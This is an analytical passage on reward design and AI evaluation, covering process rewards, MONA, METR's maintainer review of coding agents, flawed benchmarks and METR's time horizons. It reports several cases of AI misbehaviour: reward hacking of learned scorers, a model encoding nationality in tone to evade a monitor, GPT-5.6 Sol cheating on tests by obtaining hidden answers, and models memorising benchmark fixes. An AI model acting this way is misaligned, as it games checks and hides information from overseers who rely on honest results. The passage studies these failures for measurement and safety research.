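Google's penalty targeted one kind of content. A general step reward is harder because it requires judging whether each step is good. DeepSeek's developers found steps hard to define and judge, and also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*.

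The definition of a step matters because the step scores have to be combined into one reward. *VeriGate* describes two common ways to do this, taking the lowest score or multiplying the scores. With multiplication, ten steps that score 0.95 each give a reward of 0.60, while three steps that score 0.9 each give 0.73. The second solution gets the higher reward despite its weaker steps because it has fewer of them, so a model could raise its reward just by merging steps.

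Labels are also costly to collect, and *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) notes that scorers trained on them do not consistently carry over to other subjects. Even within mathematics, *VeriGate* found that step scores matched answer correctness reasonably well on a standard problem set but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions got low scores, so developers get the least reliable guidance on the problems where the model most needs help.

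Models also learn to produce whatever the scorer rates highly. In one of *VeriGate*'s comparisons, a model trained directly on step scores averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in its training but only 0.03 from a scorer it had not trained against. A second model, whose training used step scores only on problems where every attempt had failed, averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The two models earned almost the same reward for correct answers, so the first model's large lead on its own scorer reflected that scorer's biases. One of the first model's solutions to a geometry problem was verbose and neatly numbered but reached the wrong answer.

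"Inevitably" may still be too strong. Direct training on step scores ruined a 1.5-billion-parameter model's performance on school mathematics, but a 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.0%, almost the same as the 92.3% it reached with outcome rewards. But DeepSeek also used a learned reward model to judge how helpful answers were, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes the language model exploiting that one too, earning high scores while getting worse at complex reasoning.

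### Credit for steps only when the answer is right

Several methods from 2026 reward good steps only if the final answer is also correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, shows why with a training run that added points for good behavior to points for correct answers. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy was falling, because the model had found ways to collect the behavior points without getting more answers right. Changing how much each kind of point counted would only have made the problem appear elsewhere, so the book recommends withholding the behavior points whenever the answer is wrong.

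*StructReward* (2026), a method for problems that combine text and images, does this by multiplying the reward for steps by the correctness of the answer. A correct answer earns 0.25, and matching the steps of a reference solution can add 0.75 or slightly more. A wrong answer gets no credit for its steps.

Tu and colleagues use a similar rule for mathematics:

- right answer: 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)
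- wrong answer: 0

Here p is a language model's rating of the reasoning, from 1 to 5. A right answer earns between 0.7 and 1, depending on the rating. When they removed the condition and added the two parts, 34.2% of wrong answers got a rating of 3 or more. Many of their problems ask for a proof of a stated claim, so a model could copy the claim and put invalid steps before it.

Accuracy was 45.65% with the strict condition, 41.30% with a looser one that gave some credit to wrong answers, and 39.13% with none. The ranking is as expected, but the evidence is weak. The researchers trained on 105 of their 151 problems, which leaves 46, and the three percentages correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct answers. A gap of three problems could easily be luck. Also, because the problems ask for proofs, a language model judges the final answer against a human solution. A model that learned to fool that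 judge would also satisfy the condition.

Such a condition would have done little about the cheating in Google's run. If a model cheats without saying so in its reasoning and passes the task's check, its answer counts as right, and it also gets the step credit if the reasoning looks tidy.

The condition also rules out step credit on problems the model never solves. For the small model in *VeriGate*, all attempts failed on 45.6% of the problems in one standard training set and 82.9% in a harder one. After one pass through the data with outcome rewards, these figures had fallen only to 39.9% and 78.2%. *VeriGate* therefore does the reverse of the other methods, using the answer check when some attempts succeed and others fail, and step scores only when every attempt fails. On one set of competition problems, the small model got 27.7% right with this restriction and 7.2% when step scores guided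 all of its training.

### Rewarding a plan before its results are known

So far the final answer has been the more trustworthy signal, but in some tasks it isn't, because an agent that takes several actions can use the early ones to corrupt the measurement of the later ones. The case for process rewards is strongest in these tasks, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes that case.

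Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow (later ones often count for somewhat less):

credit for action 1 = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA, or myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with a judgment:

credit for action 1 = r₁ + a₁

Here a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the task's chance of success. The overseer can be a person or another model, and must make the estimate without seeing the action's results. An action that prepares a later cheat therefore gets no credit when the cheat succeeds. This works even if the overseer doesn't detect the cheat, as long as the preparation doesn't look useful. The outcome also can't bias the overseer's judgment, the way it biased the students who rated the bypass operation.

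Rewarding steps is not enough for this protection. If the step rewards are added up over the whole task, the agent still gains from an early action that looks fine but lets it cheat for reward later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on loan applications with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A model that hid the nationality in its rewritten text could therefore score higher than any model that left it out could.

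With ordinary training, the model exceeded the best score possible without nationality, yet its average penalty from the monitor was below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. The rewritten text signalled nationality through its tone. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, which in this data meant the loan was good, the rewritten text presented her low debt as a strength. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the text emphasized how little money she had left. Across the data, swapping nationalities greatly reduced this model's score.

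The model trained with MONA received the same rewards, but the reward for the decision no longer counted toward the rewriting. It scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference. Both results held across five repetitions of the training.

The monitor did not cause the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone. They think it was already inclined not to mention nationality before the training. The reward for correct decisions was enough to produce a hidden code, so a developer cannot prevent one just by not penalizing the reasoning.

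MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. The researchers also tried a shortcut in which a fixed copy of the model finished each application, and they used the quality of its decision as the approval for the rewriting. The tone began to signal nationality again, because the copy also responded to that signal.

### The price of an overseer's foresight

An agent trained with MONA learns only plans that look good to the overseer in advance. The values in this example are invented:

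| Plan | Overseer's forecast | Measured result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and sound | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Excellent but baffling | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cheat prepared in advance | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

Training on results selects the cheat, while MONA selects the familiar plan, which is worth 0.3 less than the baffling one. In the board game Go, the rules define winning exactly, so nothing corresponds to the cheat in the third row, and training on results selects the best plan. When the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, its move 37 in their second game struck top players as a blunder at first, and they later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since no human overseer would have approved it.

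The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the results an expert could expect to achieve from that point on, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the results of the best possible play, the agent plays optimally. Crude approval can also be useful. In another of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and the approval covered only whether the tests were correct. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too easy. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on good held-out tests.

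In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. But they warned against using a weak monitor as a training reward. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the cheats that survive are the ones the monitor cannot detect. Google's accidental penalty had much the same effect on written reasoning.

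MONA does not stop a cheat that fits within a single action. The model in the programming experiment could still have written a program that recognized each test and returned the expected output. An agent also benefits from making an action look better to the overseer than it is. If a model writes its reasoning and its solution in one response and gets one reward for both, MONA treats the whole response as a single action, so it would not prevent silent cheats like those in Google's run. Farquhar and colleagues suggest dividing the work into actions small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which may have to be very small for a very capable agent.

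## Software: code that passes the tests but would not be accepted

Anyone can run a program and see whether it does what it should, so code looks easier to verify than mathematical reasoning. But other people also have to read, change and build on the code, and running it shows little about how easily they could do so.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue". A contributor then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

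Each task starts from an issue that one of 12 projects has already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, a program then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, to confirm that the change has not broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. The "Verified" version dates from 2024, when OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks and kept 500.

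A pass is a realized result in one sense, because the change did make the tests succeed. But the benchmark doesn't measure whether the project could use the change, which is a separate result. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to write a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output can't distinguish the two versions. But if a maintainer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there.

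### What the maintainers accepted

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a study in March 2026 of how often project maintainers would accept code that passes the tests. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The main analysis counted any change that failed the tests as rejected.

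METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. The maintainers may sometimes have guessed from the style, but even imperfect blinding is useful because knowing the source may affect the verdict. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at changes to the files that configure servers and other computing infrastructure. Within the same projects, maintainers accepted agents' changes less often than human ones, by 4.0 percentage points when the agent was undisclosed and 10.4 points when it was disclosed. Disclosed changes may also differ in other ways, so prejudice may not explain the whole difference.

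To find out how strict the reviewers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although on average they rated them 90% of the way to being acceptable. Rejecting an AI-written change therefore doesn't always mean that it was worse than what the project normally takes. METR adjusted for this by dividing:

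normalized acceptance = share of AI changes accepted / share of human changes accepted

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its normalized score is 34/68, or 50%.

Acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward (standard error 2.7). Together the two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

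Dividing by 68% is right if reviewers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted one bad change in ten, a raw rate of 34% would correspond to (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or about 41% good changes instead of 50%, so the real gap would be wider. The 68% baseline is also uncertain. It comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. Over that range the average gap is between about 16 and 30 points, so inconsistent reviewing is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

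### Why they rejected working code

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not resolve the issue, contained bugs, or broke other code, and the tests had missed these faults. Other changes worked but were badly written, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that failed to resolve the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would have failed the tests coming from an earlier model fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in quality, which a test score would largely miss. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models by the maintainers' standards.

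Even when METR counted any change that was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were still about half of those from the tests.

METR is less confident in the gap's growth than in its size. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than normalized acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be chance. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the trend was the opposite. METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but a 50% chance of acceptance only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. Both figures rely heavily on extrapolation because most of the tasks are of similar length.

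The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents. The maintainers knew that nothing they approved would enter the project, and they worked without the automated checks they would normally have. However, METR made approval easier by telling them to ignore whether a change came with its own tests, which many projects require. The largest limit now is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025 and is several generations behind the current models, so the 24-point gap can't be assumed to hold for agents in late 2026.

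### One attempt and no feedback

The agents had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas human contributors usually revise a change after a maintainer criticizes it. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. It thinks better prompts and more work on bringing out the models' abilities would probably fix many of the problems with quality and conventions.

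The study lowers the estimate of what these agents achieved unaided, but it doesn't show that they lacked the competence. Harding and Sharadin's definition of an ability excludes outputs that were not attempts at the task, and an agent given only a bug report may not be trying to satisfy a maintainer's taste.

An experiment could separate the possibilities by giving the same agents the same issues with increasing amounts of help:

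| What the agent receives | What a rise in acceptance would suggest |
|---|---|
| The issue alone, as in METR's study | (starting point) |
| Also the project's guidelines, and notice that a maintainer will review the change | It could meet the standard but had not been aiming at it |
| Also a chance to criticize and revise its own change | It could find its own faults if given another pass |
| Also a maintainer's comments on its first version | It could correct faults that it had not found by itself |

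A second maintainer, who had not seen the comments or the earlier versions, would judge the final changes. Human programmers new to the project should work under the same conditions, since they might also do badly with one attempt and no feedback. Detailed comments can reveal the solution, so the researchers should then test the agent on fresh issues from the same project without comments. In METR's data, the maintainers accepted about 39% of the changes that passed the tests. Detecting a rise to 60% with 80% probability would take roughly 85 changes in each condition, or somewhat more if several changes address the same issue.

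The answer would matter to anyone deploying an agent. If written guidelines are enough, the fix takes almost no work. If the agent needs a maintainer's comments every time, it may still be useful, but someone has to spend time writing them.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, is close to the second row of the table because its agents receive the project's guidelines on testing and style. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion a maintainer would insist on, and other changes earn points for quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. On Cognition's harder version that autumn, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Some of the new criteria cover things a careful programmer would infer, such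 as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place.

So guidelines alone do not make current models reliable on difficult work of this kind. They may still help a lot, but the benchmark has no version without them for comparison. The scores also aren't acceptance rates, because a change can meet every essential criterion and still lose points for style. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents, although its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9%. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* reports a similar result, with Opus 5.5 solving 39.3% of senior-level tasks both correctly and with good taste.

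### Tests that correct code fails

A score based on tests can also be too low. METR had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a change worth accepting for only one issue. METR did not choose these changes at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. A rate that high would close about half of the 24-point gap.

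OpenAI found far more problems when it examined the tests instead of the code changes. It audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. That rate applies only to tasks that models often fail, but even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be flawed.

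The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the agent had no way to know. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name, so an otherwise correct solution fails if it calls the function anything else. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

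An agent can pass such tests if it has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called edit_only that the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models over as many as 15 turns to test what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the task's description and the exact fix. All the leading models that OpenAI tested had evidently been trained on some of the tasks.

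These two flaws make high scores hard to interpret. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement, and any score much above 84% would have been suspicious. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

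OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable or too narrowly tested tasks at 15 to 24%. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

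The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model passed about 587 tasks, but on the lower count only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 tasks were faulty mainly because their tests checked too little and would pass even an incomplete fix, which could explain some of these passes. For the remaining 26 or more passes, the model presumably guessed what the tests required or remembered it. The flawed tests had both raised and lowered scores.

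### Acceptance in real projects

The number of AI-written changes that real projects accept, an alternative to these benchmarks, depends heavily on who does the accepting. A natural experiment shows the difficulty. From June 12 to July 1, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. Access to Fable raised the share of changes accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points only (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

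This evidence is too weak to support the paper's title. The Fable users were already getting 92.7% of their changes accepted before the model came out, so a better model could have raised that rate by about 7 points at most. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the person who proposed the change also accepted it 95% of the time, usually without anyone else's approval. Such an acceptance shows little more than that the person finished the job, and it doesn't measure how hard the job was or how much of their time it took.

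When an outsider decides whether to accept a change, the decision may depend on more than the change itself. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software run faster. Projects that had never dealt with a particular agent accepted 37% of its fixes, while those that had already accepted 20 or more of its changes accepted 70%. Among fixes by GitHub's Copilot that maintainers accepted or rejected without comment, the accepted and rejected fixes were similar in size and in the length of their descriptions, but the accepted ones came from projects where Copilot had a longer track record. Maintainers may reasonably be using the track record to estimate competence. Or some projects may be more lenient, which would produce both the long record and the high acceptance rate.

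Rejection is not a reliable measure either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent changes reflected a clear failure by the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes research in which other rejected changes duplicated existing work or were abandoned by reviewers. Some maintainers now reject AI changes on sight. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that the number of changes that maintainers dismissed as low-quality AI output peaked in May 2026. They usually gave no reason, and some of the reasons they did give were essentially that the change looked AI-generated.

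Another approach is to measure how long accepted code lasts. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) followed lines of code until the end of 2025. Within the same projects, an agent-written line that nobody had yet changed was about 17% less likely than a human-written one to be modified at any given time. Results differed by agent. Within two weeks, developers had modified 12.0% of Devin's lines, 9.6% of human-written lines and 8.3% of lines from agents that worked under human supervision. Code may last because it is good, but also because nobody uses it or dares to change it.

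None of this replaces a repeat of METR's blinded review with current models, and the other signs of improvement are less formal. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal emulator library SwiftTerm, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the changes people send him. He writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that AI fixes went from flatly wrong or superficial to roughly right within about a year. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought the tools were probably helping developers more than they had a year earlier, but it could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because a growing number of developers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI.

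## A time horizon that depended on how cheating was counted: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, which ran the maintainers' review, is better known for its chart of **time horizons**. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. The result was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

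*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. A score of 60% means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions, but most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in two hours. The time horizon is an estimate of competence, but METR calculates it from a record of passes and fails, so someone first has to decide what counts as a pass.

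### How METR turns passes into hours

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each attempt. To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

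Each model then makes six separate runs at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a human t minutes, the curve gives

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β), so a large β means the model's success rate drops quickly as tasks get longer.

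METR's published time horizons for GPT-5 are 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which is enough to calculate the slope, β. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.386/2.45, or about 0.565, and each doubling cuts the odds of success by about 43%. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so the odds of success are e^(−0.565 × 1.81), or 0.36 to 1, which is a 26% chance.

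| Time the task takes a human expert | Predicted chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

GPT-5's success rate therefore declines gradually as tasks get longer. The curve predicts that it will complete two-thirds of one-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour ones.

The same formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, but METR does not publish such figures. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

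A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, so the figure does not mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for two hours. The figure also applies only to tasks like those in the suite. When METR used the same method in other fields, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

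### What a 50% chance means

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the model always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the rest, or that it succeeds at each one half the time. GPT-5's results were in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

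*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across METR's public data on 26 AI models. If runs of the same task were independent, METR's curve would predict all passes or all fails in about 60% of the sets of runs. The actual figure was 83%.

Repeating a task therefore adds less information than it seems to. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, six runs of one task provide about as much information about its average success rate as 1.4 runs of different tasks would. To make the estimate much more precise, METR needs more tasks, which are expensive to build and to time.

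The mixture also matters to the model's users. More attempts help only with the mixed third of tasks, so even a user who could recognize a success would get at most about two-thirds of the tasks done. But a user who learns which kinds of task the model always completes can rely on it for those, even though the average is only 50%. Measuring how often the model succeeds on every one of several attempts would distinguish the two situations, but the time horizon does not.

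### Three answers for one model

METR counts behavior as cheating if it raises the score by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. Its time horizon estimate depended heavily on how it counted the runs with cheating.

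| How METR counted the cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It had warned in May that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so two of the figures would be unreliable even without the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the remaining figure would have put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

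METR still had to judge whether the model was capable enough to be dangerous. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

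### What a cheated run shows about honest ability

Each of the three rules makes an assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Take all the runs at tasks of a certain length. Let a be the share in which the model succeeded honestly and c the share in which it cheated. Let q be the chance that it would have succeeded honestly in the runs where it cheated. Its honest success rate is then

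a + c × q

Counting cheating as failure assumes q is 0, meaning the model could not have done any of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting it as success assumes q is 1. Dropping the cheated runs assumes the model would have succeeded as often in them as in its honest runs, so q = a/(1 − c).

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with 30 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 40 cheats. The success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if the tester drops them, and 70% if they count as successes. With GPT-5's slope, these three rates correspond to time horizons of about 6, 16 and 45 hours. The curve is gradual, so a moderate change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

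A cheated run provides no direct measurement of q. A model might cheat because it is stuck, which would make q low, or because it finds a shortcut before seriously trying the task, in which case q could be as high as in its honest runs. If q in the example is 0.2, the honest success rate is 38%, so the standard rule somewhat underestimates the model and dropping the runs overestimates it.

Dropping the cheated runs would fit Harding and Sharadin's definition of an ability, since a cheat is not an attempt at the task. But it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A model could also easily exploit the rule by cheating whenever it was likely to fail, which would raise its average because those runs would not be counted.

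Counting a cheat as a success measures whether the model can pass by any means. That includes some skill, since finding a flaw in a test can be difficult. But a flaw that takes ten minutes to find might give a pass on a task that takes a person 20 hours, and finding the flaw would then count as being as hard as doing the task. The resulting time horizon is expressed in human working hours, even though the model did not do the work on the tasks where it cheated.

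For a published score, METR's standard rule is the best of the three. The model did not produce the honest result the task asked for, and scoring the attempt as a failure gives developers no reason to let their models cheat. It is also the most relevant rule for someone who will delegate similar work and expects the model to behave the same way. Such a user may even find it too lenient, because work that looks finished but was done by cheating can do more harm than an admitted failure.

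The standard rule is less useful to someone who wants to know what the model could do if it stopped cheating. The best way to find out is to fix the flaws and rerun the same tasks, which would measure q instead of assuming it. Changing the instructions could also help, because METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. If GPT-5.6 Sol then completed most of the long tasks honestly, 11.3 hours would have been a serious underestimate.

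The 11.3-hour figure is a safe minimum only if METR caught every cheat. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Any cheat they miss counts as an honest success under all three rules.

### How precise is a time horizon without cheating?

Time horizons are uncertain even for models that don't cheat. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its existing tasks and runs and refitting the curve to each sample. One of the original paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

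The choice of tasks is the largest source of this uncertainty. The suite's tasks range in length from about a second to 30 hours, so it has few of any given length, and especially few long ones. When METR left out the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so the high scores may well be genuine, but a few tasks can still change the result substantially.

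The time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In another check, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon is 9 hours instead of 12. The formula allows almost no chance of failure on very easy tasks, so when a model fails a few, the best-fitting curve is flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

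This sensitivity is worst for the strongest models because the suite has no tasks long enough to show where their success rates drop below 50%. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of 30-hour tasks. Its horizon is about 49 hours with a slope of 0.565, 122 hours with a slope of 0.2, and about 500 hours with a slope of 0.1. Without longer tasks, the tester can't tell which slope is right. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures of 71 and 270 hours are both longer than any task in the suite, so they depend on extending the curve beyond the data.

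The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had to use experts' estimates for 29% of the tasks. These errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but not among the tasks with the longest recorded times. Those times are usually too long, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. METR roughly calculates that correcting for this would reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

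METR's conventions also affect the number of hours. METR ignores people who failed at a task, often because they failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting each failure as evidence that the task takes longer would lengthen the task times. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise them by about 25%. Engineers at a leading AI company would probably be faster than the professionals METR hires, so timing them instead would shorten the task times and therefore every model's horizon.

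Most of these choices would change a time horizon by less than a factor of two, but how GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was counted changed its horizon by a factor of more than 20.

### Estimating difficulty from the results

METR's curve measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so two tasks that each take ten minutes count as equally hard for an AI. That is clearly wrong if nearly every model passes one and only the strongest pass the other. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, avoids this error by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results.

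The difficulty of a task depends on how able the models that failed it were, while the ability of a model depends on how difficult the tasks it passed were. Item response theory therefore estimates both together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the two:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of passing a task with a difficulty of 1 and a 27% chance of passing one with a difficulty of 3. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of passes and fails. This also lets researchers compare models that took different tests. If two models each pass half of their tasks, but one had tasks that most other models fail, that model gets the higher ability.

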